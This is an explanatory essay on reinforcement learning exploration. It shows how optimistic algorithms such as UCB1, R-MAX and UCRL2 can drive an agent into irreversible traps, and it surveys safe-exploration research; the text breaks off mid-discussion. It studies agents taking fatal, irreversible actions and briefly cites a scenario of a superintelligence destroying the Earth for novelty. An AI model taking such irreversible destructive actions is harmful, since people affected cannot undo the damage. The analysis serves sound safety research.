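# Optimism in the face of uncertainty and the danger of unknown, possibly fatal states

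## Learning by trial and error when some mistakes are final

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right answers. It tries something, receives a number that measures how well the attempt went, and adjusts what it does next. Many of the algorithms with the strongest theoretical guarantees rely on *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. They treat an untried action as if it were as good as the evidence allows, so they try it.

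Trial and error is an efficient way to learn as long as the learner can undo its mistakes. If it can't, a single try may destroy everything it would have gained later. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that every error is recoverable. The paper gives self-driving cars as an example where this assumption fails, since no amount of good driving makes up for a crash.

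### Agents, rewards and values

An *agent* is whatever makes the choices, for instance a program or a robot. Everything it interacts with is its *environment*. At each time step the agent is in some *state*, picks an *action*, receives a *reward* (a single number) and moves to a next state. *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives the example of an agent in state 65 that takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and moves to state 15. Its next action brings a reward of −4 and returns it to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time receives a reward of 5 and moves to state 44. The same action in the same state had two different results because the environment is partly random, but the probability of each result stays fixed. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in which state, and the agent's job is to find a policy that earns a lot of reward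 over the long run.

The standard formal model of this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards. "Markov" means that those probabilities are assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. In a learning problem, the agent does not know the probabilities or rewards in advance.

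"A lot of reward over the long run" usually means a high *discounted value*. This is the sum of all future rewards, with a reward n steps away multiplied by γⁿ, where the *discount factor* γ is a number below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 0.35 of the same reward now. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview with the same title as the older survey, describes the discount factor as an assumption about survival, namely that the interaction ends with probability 1 − γ at each step. At γ = 0.9, the interaction lasts ten steps on average. The agent's actions don't affect this probability, so it gives the agent no reason to be careful, unlike the endings discussed below, which the agent causes.

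A reward of r on every step forever adds up to r/(1 − γ), which is 10r when γ is 0.9. It is convenient to multiply the sum by 1 − γ, as Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, does:

V = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do these *normalised* values. A value of 0.6 is equivalent to a reward of 0.6 at every step.

### Exploring, exploiting and regret

The simplest learning problem has only one state. In the *k-armed bandit*, which Kaelbling and colleagues use to introduce the subject, an agent has a fixed total number of pulls across k gambling machines. Each machine pays 1 or 0 with its own unknown probability. If one machine has paid well so far, the agent can *exploit* what it knows and keep pulling that one, or it can *explore* and try one it knows less about. Exploring is worth more in a longer game, because the agent has more pulls left to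 benefit from what it discovers.

To reason about this, the agent must represent what it does not know. A Bayesian agent starts with a *prior*, a probability for each hypothesis before any evidence, and uses Bayes' rule to turn it into a *posterior* as evidence comes in. If the agent starts out regarding every payout probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after n pulls and w wins it should expect the next pull to pay with probability (w + 1)/(n + 2). This is one half for a machine that has never been pulled and two thirds for one that has paid on three of four pulls.

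*Regret* is the reward that a reference policy would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. The reference is usually the best possible policy, though Plaut and colleagues use a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy that the agent can ask for help and that need not be optimal. Kaelbling and colleagues recommend measuring regret rather than the speed of learning because regret counts mistakes wherever they happen, including the serious ones an algorithm may make in order to learn fast. Theorists usually study how regret grows with the number of steps, T. If it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero, and the learner has in that sense mastered its environment. If it grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps losing a fixed amount per step indefinitely.

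In the bandit problem, a bad choice wastes one pull, because every machine is still available on the next turn. In most environments worth worrying about, a bad choice can also limit what the agent can do next.

### Traps and catastrophes

Kosoy gives a minimal example of a *trap*, a state or set of states that the agent cannot leave and in which reward is permanently lower than it could have been. The agent starts in a state where action *a* earns 1 per step and keeps it there. Action *b* takes it to a second state, where it earns 0 forever whatever it does.

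A trap can be a set of states because an agent may still be able to move around inside it, like a robot that can drive around the floor of a pit but cannot climb out. For tasks with a goal, *TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on learning reward functions from demonstrations, defines a trap as a set of non-goal states from which every action leads, with probability 1, to another state in the set. It also notes that traps typically carry no label and no negative reward, so the agent gets no signal that it has gone wrong.

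Both halves of the definition matter. A room that locks behind the agent but gives the maximum reward forever is not a trap, and neither is a low-reward room that the agent can leave. The size of the loss does not matter, so a sealed room that gives 0.59 per step forever is formally a trap for an agent that could have had 0.6. Unlike the loss from one wasted step, the loss from a trap does not shrink as the agent gives more weight to future rewards. Wasting one step that would have given 0.6 lowers normalised value by (1 − γ) × 0.6, which is 0.06 at γ = 0.9 and 0.006 at γ = 0.99. Staying forever in a room that gives 0, when 0.6 per step was available, lowers it by 0.6 at any discount factor.

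A *catastrophe* is a loss that no later behaviour can recover, such as the car crash above. Entering a trap is the formal case. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) offer two interpretations of an agent's destruction. It could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that the agent's observations and rewards no longer depend on what it does. Under the second interpretation, the agent might still receive rewards.

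Even a small chance of catastrophe on each attempt can determine which choice is better in the long run. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points per trip and the safe route 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of about 8,900 points, while a robot on the safe route keeps earning indefinitely. Baumann and colleagues use the example to warn against optimising averages over many runs when one cares about a single robot's life. In this example, however, the problem is the short horizon,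 because the expected total also favours the safe route over 23 or more trips. The robot's designer also knows that the risk is 1%. A learner facing an unfamiliar route does not know whether the risk is 0, 1% or 100%, and the direct way to find out is to take the route.

### Environments without traps

An environment is *communicating* if, for any two states, some policy gets the agent from the first to the second in finite expected time. A building with ordinary doors and stairs is communicating, unless one of the doors locks behind whoever goes through it, leaving no way back. Communicating environments have no traps, since the agent can always get back to wherever the reward was better.

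How long getting back takes is a separate matter, and the *diameter* measures it. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

D = max over s, s′ of min over π of E[T(s′ | π, s)]

where T(s′ | π, s) is the number of steps that policy π needs to reach state s′ from state s. In words: for each pair of states, take the fastest policy for getting from one to the other, and D is the expected travel time for the worst pair. A corridor of ten rooms in which the agent moves one room per step has a diameter of 9. Two rooms with a stiff door between them, which gives way on one push in ten, have a diameter of 10. Auer and colleagues introduced the measure because an exploring agent may stumble into a bad part of the environment and need about D steps to get out again, so D is roughly the price of a mistake. It therefore appears in regret bounds,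 which are mathematical limits on how much a learner can lose. When there is a trap the diameter is infinite, and a limit of this kind says nothing.

An environment can have infinite diameter even if no mistake in it is final. If an agent leaves a poor starting room for a better place and can never return, the diameter is infinite, but the agent has lost nothing.

Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Cohen and colleagues call an environment *ergodic* if a suitable policy can reach every state from every other, which is close to "communicating" as defined here. Baumann and colleagues reserve the word for the much stronger condition that every fixed policy, sensible or not, ends up in a single recurring set of states, with no second set to get stuck in.

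Traps also complicate the measurement of regret, which compares a learner with a reference policy. One way is to run the reference policy from the start and compare the two totals, as Auer and colleagues do. Another is to compare the learner, at each point it reaches, with how well the reference policy would do from there. In a communicating environment the learner can always get back to where the reference policy would have been, so the second comparison hides no permanent loss, but in an environment with traps it does. Plaut and colleagues note that the second comparison counts a learner as successful even if it has trapped itself in permanently low reward, because every action is then equally good. *Asymptotic optimality*, which means eventually doing as well as possible from wherever the agent then is, has the same feature, since an agent in a trap is acting optimally by this standard,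 as Cohen and colleagues remark.

### Why no learner can avoid every trap

No algorithm can avoid traps in every environment. Comparing Kosoy's two-state example with a twin in which actions *a* and *b* swap roles shows why. At the first step the learner has seen nothing that distinguishes the two, so it must choose *b* with the same probability, q, in both. It falls into the trap at once with probability q in the original and 1 − q in the twin. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so every algorithm does very badly in at least one of the two environments.

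*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* contains an early version of this problem, in which the agent's first output sends it to heaven, with reward 1 forever, or to hell, with reward 0 forever. Plaut and colleagues call their version the "Heaven or Hell" problem. They conclude that ignoring an untried action and trying it are both too risky, because it might lead to paradise or to disaster. This argument assumes that the learner has no information about where the action leads. Kosoy concludes that the learner needs some prior knowledge, either written down in advance or supplied by a person along the way.

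### The door example

In a slightly richer case, the learner has some information to guide its choice. It stands in a hall with one door that it has never opened. The door leads to one of two rooms, and the learner cannot come back from either. The good room gives a reward of 1 on every step forever, while the other room is sealed and always gives 0. The learner's prior probability of finding the good room is p. The discount factor is 0.9, values are normalised, and the learner has three options on each step in the hall.

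| Action | Reward on that step | What follows | What the learner finds out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in the hall | 0.6 | The same choice again | Nothing about the room |
| Look through a window | 0 | The same choice again | Which room it is |
| Enter the door | 1 or 0 | The same reward forever | Which room it is, too late to use |

Staying in the hall forever has a value of 0.6, the good room has a value of 1, and the sealed room has a value of 0. The sealed room is a trap, but the learner can leave the hall at any time.

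A learner that enters at once has a normalised regret of 0.6 if the room is the sealed one, and a learner that always stays in the hall has a normalised regret of 0.4 if the room is the good one. Either way, the learner loses a fixed amount on every step, forever. Only the cautious learner can change its mind on any later step, but staying in the hall produces no evidence about the door, so its posterior remains at p and it never gets a reason to enter.

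The window separates the example from heaven-or-hell problems and makes it resemble the *tiger problem*, which Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman published in 1994. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent can listen before it opens one. In the version that MIT (2025) teaches, listening carries a penalty of 1 and is right 85% of the time, escaping earns a reward of 10, and meeting the tiger carries a penalty of 100. In R Documentation's *Tiger*, however, the problem restarts after each opened door, so an agent that meets the tiger gets another try, whereas the sealed room is permanent.

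Ordinary trial and error does badly when some mistakes are final. A common rule for exploring, *ε-greedy*, takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action that currently looks best. The 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning* notes that this keeps the learner trying every action in every state. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the learner has at least a 1 in 30 chance of walking through the door by accident on each step, or about 97% over a hundred steps, even if it has already looked through the window and seen the sealed room. The usual way to reduce needless exploring is to shrink ε over time, but if ε shrinks only as fast as 1/t, where t counts the steps, the learner still enters eventually with probability 1.

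So trying actions at random is a poor rule, but never trying anything also has drawbacks. A better rule for untried actions that may be fatal would have to account for what the learner believes, what it could find out without committing itself, and which actions it can undo.

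## What optimism in the face of uncertainty tells an agent to do

Optimism in the face of uncertainty is a rule for choosing actions. The agent keeps a set of models of its environment, containing every model that the data so far still allow. It works out how much each policy would earn if the most favourable of those models were true, and follows the policy for which this figure is highest:

choose the π that maximises max over ν in M of V(π, ν)

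Here M is the set of models still allowed, and V(π, ν) is the value of policy π in model ν. The agent acts on the best case it can't exclude, even if it doesn't believe that case is likely.

Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, give an example that distinguishes optimism from merely seeking out the unknown. One option returns between 0 and 0.3, and another returns between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that chose only to reduce its uncertainty would try the first, because its range is wider. An optimistic agent ignores it, because its best case is worse than the other option's worst case. If a third option returns between 0.2 and 0.85, the optimistic agent takes it, even though the midpoint of its range is 0.525, compared with 0.75 for the second option. Sunehag and Hutter consider this a reasonable choice for an agent facing a long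 sequence of decisions in an unknown environment.

Algorithms differ in how they represent the set of models and in how much data they need before they exclude one.

### Optimistic initial values

In the simplest version, which uses no explicit models, the agent keeps an estimate of what each action is worth, starts every estimate far too high, and always takes the action with the highest estimate. Trying an action brings its estimate down towards the truth, so the actions the agent has tried least tend to have the highest estimates.

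Suppose that machine A always pays 0.6 and machine B always pays 0.2. The agent starts both estimates at 5 and averages this 5 with the real payouts as if it were the first one. One pull of A lowers A's estimate to 2.8, so the agent turns to B, and one pull of B lowers B's estimate to 2.6. The agent keeps switching between them as both estimates fall. After n pulls of each machine, A's estimate is 0.6 + 4.4/(n + 1) and B's is 0.2 + 4.8/(n + 1). B's estimate falls to 0.6 on its eleventh pull, and the agent never pulls B again because A's estimate always stays above 0.6.

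If both estimates had started at 1, the agent would have pulled B only once. Szita and Lőrincz point out in *The many faces of optimism* that very high initial values take a long time to correct. But low initial values are risky when payouts are random, because a good machine may pay nothing on its first few pulls and the agent may then abandon it. Kaelbling and colleagues note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning* that the designer can make this risk as small as desired but never eliminate it.

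When there are several states, the high estimates also spread to neighbouring states. A familiar room next to an unexplored corridor gets a high value because it leads there, so the agent will cross familiar rooms to reach the corridor.

Researchers used this idea for years before anyone could explain in general why it worked. In 1990, Richard Sutton's Dyna system added a bonus for exploring. In 1993, Leslie Kaelbling published *interval estimation*, in which the agent computes a confidence interval for each action's chance of success and takes the action with the highest upper bound. A 1996 survey by Kaelbling and colleagues still listed optimism among the "ad hoc" techniques.

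### UCB1

UCB1 turns the upper end of a confidence interval into a short formula for bandit problems. The letters stand for "upper confidence bound". As Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, describe it, the agent plays each machine once and from then on plays whichever has the highest index:

index = average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of pulls so far, n is the number of pulls of this machine, and ln is the natural logarithm. Payouts lie between 0 and 1. After 102 pulls, the situation might be as follows.

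| Machine | Pulls | Average payout | Bonus | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 100 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | 2 | 0.2 | 2.15 | 2.35 |

The agent pulls B, although B looks much worse. B's index is higher than any possible payout because two pulls give so little information about B. If B keeps averaging 0.2, the agent pulls it about 18 more times in a row before A's index is higher again.

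The size of the bonus comes from the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound. Under this bound, the probability that a machine's true mean lies a or more above the average of n payouts is at most e^(−2na²). Setting a equal to the bonus makes this limit 1/t⁴, which is less than one in 100 million at t = 102. The index is therefore an optimistic estimate that the true mean very rarely exceeds. Because ln t keeps growing, a machine's index rises slowly while the agent plays the others, so UCB1 always returns to it eventually.

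Auer and colleagues proved that if a machine's mean is Δ below the best one, the agent pulls it on average at most 8 ln T/Δ² + 4.3 times in T pulls. For a gap of 0.4, that is at most about 465 of the first 10,000 pulls and 695 of the first million. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins showed in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically, so no other rule can achieve slower than logarithmic growth. In the lecture slides *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Cesa-Bianchi credits the policy to a 1995 paper by Agrawal. The 2002 paper by Auer and colleagues added a limit that holds at every T, whereas earlier results held only as T approached infinity.

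### R-MAX

A bandit player can go straight to any machine, but an agent in an environment with several states also has to plan a route to whatever it has not tried. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) makes this possible by putting the optimism into the model that the agent plans with. The algorithm counts how many times the agent has tried each action in each state, and treats a state-action pair as known after m tries.

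1. Every pair starts out unknown. In the agent's model, an unknown pair leads with certainty to an imaginary extra state that gives the maximum reward on every step forever. Szita and Lőrincz call this state the "Garden of Eden".
2. The agent computes the policy that would earn the most over the next T steps if the model were true, and follows it.
3. It records the rewards and the states it reaches. Once it has tried a pair m times, it replaces the imaginary outcome with the frequencies it observed, and plans again.

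The agent always takes the action that is best under its model. Because the model assigns high values to unknown state-action pairs, the agent often ends up trying one without ever deciding to explore.

In their proof, Brafman and Tennenholtz use an m of roughly (4NTR/ε)³ for N states, a planning horizon of T steps, a maximum reward of R and a permitted error of ε. With ten states, ten steps, a maximum reward of 1 and an error of 0.1, m is 64 billion. Anyone who runs R-MAX has to choose a far smaller m, and even then the algorithm can be slow. Rao and Whiteson attribute its poor results in practice to the period before a state-action pair becomes known, when R-MAX explores at random within each state.

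Szita and Lőrincz compared R-MAX with their own optimistic algorithm, which uses the same imaginary state but updates its model after every step. One of their tests has six machines, each of which pays out by sending the agent to a different room where it can collect rewards. The machine least likely to pay out does so once in a hundred pulls. Over 5,000 steps, R-MAX collected about 2.8 million in reward and their algorithm collected about 10 million.

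### UCRL2

UCRL2, from the paper in which Auer and colleagues introduced the diameter, also narrows its set of models gradually. For each state-action pair, the agent records the average reward and the frequency of each next state. It puts a margin of error around both that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times it has tried that pair. The plausible models are all the Markov decision processes that fit within these margins, and with high probability they include the true environment.

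The agent then looks for the policy and the plausible model that together give the highest average reward. To do so, it ranks the possible next states from best to worst and moves as much probability from the worst to the best as the margin allows. Suppose an action has led to three states with frequencies 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, from best to worst, and the margin allows changes that add up to 0.2. The optimistic model then has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The agent follows the resulting policy until the number of times it has tried some state-action pair has doubled since it last planned. Then it recomputes the margins and plans again.

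At first the margins are too wide to rule out any destination. With two states, two actions and an allowed failure probability of 0.1, an agent at step 100 must have tried a state-action pair at least 59 times before they rule one out. Until then, UCRL2 models the pair as certain to lead to the best state, much as R-MAX does with its imaginary state. The proven limit on UCRL2's regret grows with the diameter.

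### Why optimism works, and what it assumes

All four algorithms are optimistic because an optimistic agent is either right and gets high reward, or wrong and finds out. Brafman and Tennenholtz were the first to formally justify this reasoning for environments with several states.

Suppose that an R-MAX agent follows its policy for T steps and that its model is accurate for the known pairs. In the model, this policy earns at least as much as the best policy would earn in reality, because the model's only error is to overrate the unknown pairs. If the agent tries no unknown pair, its real rewards match the model and it does about as well as possible. An agent that earns much less than the best policy must therefore have a good chance of trying an unknown pair. With a maximum reward of 1, an agent whose average reward is 0.1 or more below the optimum has at least a 10% chance of trying one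 within the T steps. The number of pairs is finite and each becomes known after m tries, so the agent can't keep earning much less than the best policy forever.

UCB1 has the same logic. The agent pulls a worse machine only while the index overrates it, and each pull makes the bonus smaller.

The argument for optimism relies on the unstated premise that the agent survives to use what it learns. A disappointing result is useful in this argument because it improves later decisions, so the agent must still have decisions to improve. Such decisions are guaranteed in a bandit problem, but not when actions lead to new states.

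Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge this, and describe an agent that begins in a state where one action is right and every other action leads somewhere with very low value. Without prior knowledge, the agent can learn which action is right only if it can return to the first state often enough to compare them. They therefore regard their results as mainly interesting for environments in which every state is reachable from every other. Their theorem also covers other environments, but it guarantees little there, because it rates a policy by the average reward the policy guarantees from the worst starting state. If the environment contains a sealed room with a reward of 0, every policy is rated 0, and an agent that has locked itself in the room still meets the standard.

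### Optimistic and random exploration

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classifies optimism as *directed* exploration, because the agent uses what it has learned to decide where to explore. The ε-greedy rule is *undirected*, because when it explores it is as likely to pick a poor action as a promising one. With two machines and ε = 0.1, it pulls the worse one at random on 5% of turns, or 500 times in 10,000 pulls and 50,000 times in a million. Those 50,000 pulls are about 70 times UCB1's limit for the worse machine when the machines' average payoffs differ by 0.4.

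Shrinking ε over time removes much of this disadvantage. When Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer compared algorithms on seven bandit problems, ε-greedy with a well-chosen schedule did best on almost all of them. But its performance dropped quickly when the schedule was wrong, and no single setting worked reasonably well on all seven.

Random exploration does much worse when the agent has to take many correct actions in a row. In a corridor of 20 rooms with a reward at the far end, suppose one action in each room leads onwards and the other sends the agent back to the start, and the agent doesn't know which is which. An ε-greedy learner has nothing to exploit until it finds the reward, so it acts at random and needs about 2.1 million steps on average to make 20 correct choices in a row. An R-MAX agent with m = 1 tries each wrong action at most once and reaches the reward within 230 steps.

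Szita and Lőrincz report a similar result from a maze of 50 by 50 squares, with a reward of 1,000 in the far corner and rewards of 500 in two other corners. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.2 did not find the main goal in any of 20 runs, and with ε = 0.4 it found it in four. Their optimistic agent found it in all 20. The maze also contained squares with penalties, but each penalty was only 10 points and the agent could walk out again, so the test favoured an algorithm that tries everything once.

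Amin and colleagues add that random exploration can be unsafe, especially for robots, because the agent may keep repeating a harmful action. An optimistic agent stops once the evidence rules out a good outcome, which is an advantage if the agent can survive the first few attempts.

Optimism also came to dominate the theory. Neustroev and de Weerdt observed in *Generalized Optimistic Q-Learning with Provable Efficiency* that every provably efficient algorithm then known for learning without an explicit model was optimistic.

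### Optimism in general environments

R-MAX and UCRL2 assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) drops this assumption. Its agent starts with a finite list of candidate environments of any kind, including ones where what happens next depends on the whole history. In the simplest case, all of them are deterministic. The agent picks the environment in which it could earn the most reward, and follows the best policy for that environment until an observation contradicts it. The agent then rules out every candidate that doesn't fit the history and picks the most favourable of the rest.

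If the true environment is on the list, the agent eventually behaves optimally. The list is finite, so the agent's observations can contradict its chosen candidate only finitely many times. After the last contradiction, everything the agent sees agrees with its candidate, so it receives the reward that the candidate predicts. That reward is at least as high as the best it could get in the true environment, because the agent chose the most favourable candidate from a list that included the true environment.

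Sunehag and Hutter also prove a bound on the number of mistakes. With 100 candidates and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's normalised value is more than 0.01 below the best available on at most about 4,600 steps. When chance is involved, an observation may never contradict a candidate outright, so the agent drops any candidate that makes the history much less probable than the best-fitting one does. The guarantee then holds with high probability instead of certainty.

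The theorem doesn't require that the agent can return to earlier states, so it covers environments with traps. But it guarantees only asymptotic optimality, which an agent can also reach inside a trap. In their 2015 paper, Sunehag and Hutter say that optimistic agents test whether a policy is as good as it might be, but not whether something is bad or very bad.

### The optimist at the door

In the door example, nothing the learner has seen rules out either the good room or the sealed one. The good room is the more favourable hypothesis, so the optimist plans as if it were true.

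The optimist enters at once, because under that hypothesis doing so has a normalised value of 1. Staying in the hall for one step and then entering is worth 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.96, and looking through the window first is worth 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

The prior probability p does not appear in this calculation. The optimist enters whether p is 0.9 or one in a million, even though in the second case the expected value of entering is only 0.000001 and staying in the hall is worth 0.6. It would stay in the hall only if p were 0, because the good room would then not be among its hypotheses.

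The optimist doesn't look first either, even though one look would resolve the uncertainty and mean giving up only a single step's reward. Looking is useful because it might reveal the sealed room, but the optimist plans as if there were no such room. If looking took no time and meant giving up no reward, the optimist would be indifferent to it. An R-MAX agent that did not know what staying and looking do would treat those actions as unknown too, and might happen to look before it entered, but not in order to find out about the room.

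If the optimist were told that it could not leave the room once inside, it would never enter, whereas the ε-greedy learner could still enter at random. Without being told, the optimist can only learn this by entering, and by then it is trapped.

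## The argument that optimism leads to catastrophe

The optimist in the door example takes one fatal risk because it has only one door. In an environment with many untried actions, the same rule leads it to take many such risks. The argument that this ends in catastrophe has four premises:

1. An optimistic agent ranks actions by the highest value that the evidence still allows.
2. This upper bound tends to be higher the less the agent knows about an action, and it does not depend on how bad the worst case is.
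3. Fatal actions tend to be among the untried ones, because no agent comes back from a fatal action with data about it.
4. A fatal trial leaves the agent no chance to correct its estimate.

The conclusion is that the agent keeps trying unknown actions until one is fatal. "Fatal" here covers any catastrophe, including a trap that the agent survives.

Researchers have made versions of this argument since at least 2012, when Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* criticised algorithms that simply favour rarely visited states. The paper points out that most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored much. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda, names R-MAX as a method that makes no attempt to avoid dangerous situations, because it treats unexplored actions optimistically. Its example is a person who wants to learn about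 tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about tigers, and who needs very little prior knowledge to tell which is safer.

Kosoy says that optimism is usually defended on the grounds that a mistaken optimist soon finds out, and that this defence fails badly when there are traps. He suggests being optimistic only about uncertainty that can be resolved with little loss. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, likewise object that optimism assumes later gains can make up for early mistakes.

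### How small risks add up

If each of n untried actions has an independent probability p of being fatal, an agent that tries them all survives with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Untried actions | Survival if each is fatal with probability 0.1% | Survival if each is fatal with probability 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 99% | 90% |
| 100 | 90% | 37% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.004% |

Even a small environment, with 50 states and ten actions in each, has 500 state-action pairs. If each action carries a 1% risk of death, the agent is more likely than not to be dead after 69 trials. For a 90% chance of surviving all 500, the risk per action could be no more than about 0.02%.

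Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) base a learning problem on this multiplication in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of the payoffs instead of their sum. An agent that scores 1 in 99 rounds and 0 in one round has an average of 0.99 but a product of 0.

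The figures in the table depend on the risks being independent. If the only danger is instead a 1% chance that the robot has a faulty battery, which will explode when it switches on any motor, its chance of surviving is 99% whether it tries one motor or 500.

The agent's chance of survival also depends on whether the 1% describes its ignorance about an action or a risk that recurs with every attempt. If an action either always kills or never does, an agent that has survived it once can safely repeat it. If every attempt carries a 1% risk, each repetition adds to the danger. An R-MAX agent that needs five tries before it treats an action as known makes 500 attempts to learn 100 actions, so its chance of survival is under 1%, compared with 37% if it tried each action once.

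However, an agent that starts with high estimates stops exploring once it finds an action as good as it hoped. Suppose that each untried action is fatal with probability 1%, gives the maximum reward forever with probability 10%, and is otherwise mediocre. With plenty of actions available, the agent has a 91% chance of finding a maximum-reward action before a fatal one. If only one action in a thousand gives the maximum reward, this chance falls to 9%. The conclusion that the agent explores until it dies therefore holds only if actions as good as it imagines are rare or don't exist.

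### What the upper bound leaves out

An optimist compares actions by their highest possible values, so their lowest possible values don't affect its choice. Even if the sealed room in the door example gave a reward of −1,000,000 per step instead of 0, the optimist would still value entering at 1 and walk in. UCB1 pulls every machine once before it computes any index, so it tries a machine that might electrocute the player just as readily as one that might pay nothing.

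An optimist does account for a danger that appears in every model it considers plausible. Suppose chance decides which room lies behind the door, and the learner's data put the probability of the sealed room between 20% and 60%. In the most favourable model, entering is worth 0.8, which is more than the 0.6 for staying in the hall, so the optimist enters. If the data put the probability between 45% and 60%, entering is worth at most 0.55, so the optimist stays. The pessimistic figure of 60% doesn't affect either decision.

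In Moldovan and Abbeel's simulations of a Mars rover, a rover that received a bonus for revealing uncertain terrain, regardless of whether it could return, soon got stuck in a crater. It was exploring an area of 2 km by 1 km and could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only slopes of up to 5 degrees. Over 15,000 steps, it reduced the entropy of its map, a measure of uncertainty, by 3,214 units. A version that had to preserve a 98% chance of returning explored more effectively, reducing entropy by 7,680 units.

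Like an optimist, an agent that plans with averages can overlook this kind of danger, as Moldovan and Abbeel show. Suppose an exit is equally likely to be always open or always jammed. A planner that merges these possibilities into one average model gets an exit that opens on half of all attempts. In that model the agent is certain to get out if it keeps pushing, but in reality it has an even chance of being stuck forever.

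*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves a similar point for planners that predict only the average result of each action. The proof uses two environments in which an agent can reach its goal by a quick crossing or a longer detour. The crossing is always safe in one environment, but in the other it leads with probability p to a state that the agent can't leave. The average prediction is the same in both, so the planner behaves the same way in both and loses time in at least one. If an episode lasts 100 time units, the crossing takes 20 and p is one half, the losses in the two environments add up to at least 20 units. Cohen and colleagues argue that any agent guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment is also reckless.

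### Why fatal actions are often untried

If each action always has the same result, the actions a surviving agent has tried are not fatal, so any fatal actions must be among those it has not tried.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) defines risk by whether a state is known. The agent starts with a memory of states and actions from a safe controller. A state is known if it is close enough to one in the memory; otherwise it is unknown. All the states that cause damage or injury are unknown, as are many harmless ones. The agent assigns a risk of 0 to every known state and 1 to every unknown state. R-MAX, in contrast, assumes that unknown states give the maximum reward.

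The risk per trial can even rise as the agent explores. Suppose that ten of 1,000 actions are fatal. At first, 1% of the untried actions are fatal. The agent has only about a 0.1% chance of surviving 500 different actions, but if it does, all ten fatal ones are among the remaining 500, and the risk is 2%. If it survives 900, the risk is 10%, even though every action it has tried has succeeded.

Familiar actions can also be dangerous when their results vary. The delivery robot that drives through a crowd may complete 50 trips and be destroyed on the next one. Past survival is evidence that the risk is low, but it doesn't show that the risk is zero.

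The premise also assumes that the agent can learn only from its own experience. If engineers record how one robot was destroyed, the next robot can start with that record. García and Fernández point out that an agent without such help has to visit a harmful state before it can label that state as harmful.

In games and simulators, an agent can do this repeatedly because it starts again from the beginning after each death. Liaw and Plaut note that theorists usually assume either such resets or an environment in which the agent can reach any state from any other. Under either assumption, the fourth premise is false, and the agent can still use what it learns from a disappointing trial. Cohen and colleagues compare the assumption that every state is reachable with the assumption that noise has a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. An algorithm designed for Gaussian noise often does only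 slightly worse when the noise has a different distribution, whereas one designed for an environment without traps may fail completely if there are any.

### Blindness to danger and attraction to danger

Some versions of the argument go further and suggest that a curious agent would be drawn to destructive acts. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) raises the possibility that a superintelligent system might destroy the Earth simply because nobody had done it before. Such a system would have to value novelty for its own sake, whereas an optimistic agent tries something new only if the result could be better than what it already has.

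An optimist gives a harmless unknown action and a deadly one the same score if the evidence allows the same best case for both, so it neither avoids nor favors the deadly one. If one of 100 such actions is fatal, the optimist has a 1% chance of choosing it next, the same as if it picked at random.

An optimistic agent may run into danger more often than one that ignores novelty. Suppose an agent has 900 familiar actions that are safe and 100 untried ones, one of which is fatal. If it chooses at random among all 1,000, it has a 0.1% chance of picking the fatal action. If it is optimistic and chooses only from the untried actions, the chance is 1%. The risk is higher only because fatal actions are more common among the untried ones. If the familiar actions were more dangerous, optimism would lead the agent away from danger.

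Liaw and Plaut simulate these cases separately. In each round an agent sees a number, and the farther the number is from zero, the less familiar the situation. The agent can abstain, for a reward of 0, or commit to a policy it learned earlier. In one version, committing always gives a reward of 1, so unfamiliar situations are harmless. In the other, the reward for committing is 1 minus the number's distance from zero, so an input of 50 leads to a reward of −49.

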